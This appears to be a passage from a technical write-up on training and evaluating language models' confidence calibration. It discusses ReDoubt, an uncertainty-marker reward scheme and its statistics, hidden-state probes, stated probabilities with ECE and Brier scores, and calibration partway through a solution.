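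Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. One of them, ReDoubt, first trains a model to answer correctly, then freezes its reasoning and trains only its confidence. Freezing the reasoning keeps the model's success rates from changing while it learns to predict them. But it doesn't broaden the range of confidence values the model tries, so the preparation still helped.

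The same habits could affect STL. If a judge rates nearly every state highly, the highest of five ratings will also be high, so the training texts will contain few low numbers.

### Signalling doubt during reasoning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a special "uncertain" marker while it reasons. A program can respond by searching for evidence before the model settles on an answer. The rewards depend on the final answer and on whether the marker appeared:

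| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

These rewards make the marker a rough statement of value. If the model's chance of success is p, omitting the marker earns 7p − 2 on average and writing it earns 3.5p. Writing the marker therefore earns more when p is below 0.57, assuming that doing so doesn't change the answer. But the reward is the same wherever the marker appears, so the best way to maximize reward would be to wait until the reasoning is finished, when the model has the most information about its answer. In practice, the first marker appeared at points throughout the response, probably because the model was prompted to write it whenever it was unsure of a fact.

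On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% before training to 59% after. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a properly formatted final answer also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives about 30% before training and 29% after, so accuracy may have risen only because the model learned to finish its responses.

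Guo and colleagues then added a hidden-state probe to decide which markers should trigger a search for evidence. On a development set, the trained model and probe flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. Of the questions they flagged, 83% had wrong answers. If wrong answers were as common on the development set as on the six sets, flagging every question would have been right about 71% of the time.

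The same team separately trained a model to state a probability after its answer. The training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, with accuracy almost unchanged at 35.8%. Stating a probability of 35.8% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model's stated probabilities carried information about individual answers. The marker has no comparable test because it isn't a probability.

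### Calibration in the middle of a solution

In CALIBER, the model gives a probability at the start and end of a response, but good calibration at those points doesn't guarantee good calibration in between. A model could correctly give 60% at the start and 90% or 10% once it had an answer, and still become steadily more pessimistic along the way, as Claude did in its coding runs. STL rates unfinished work, but its search results don't show whether the ratings match success rates.

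The test of Shan and colleagues' generative critic comes closest, but its squared error doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

Training on intermediate states needn't take much compute. As with an ordinary critic, the result of an attempt can serve as the target for every probability the model stated during it. Each target is noisy but, unlike a self-generated rating, right on average for the policy that made the attempt. Testing takes more compute because it still requires Monte Carlo values.
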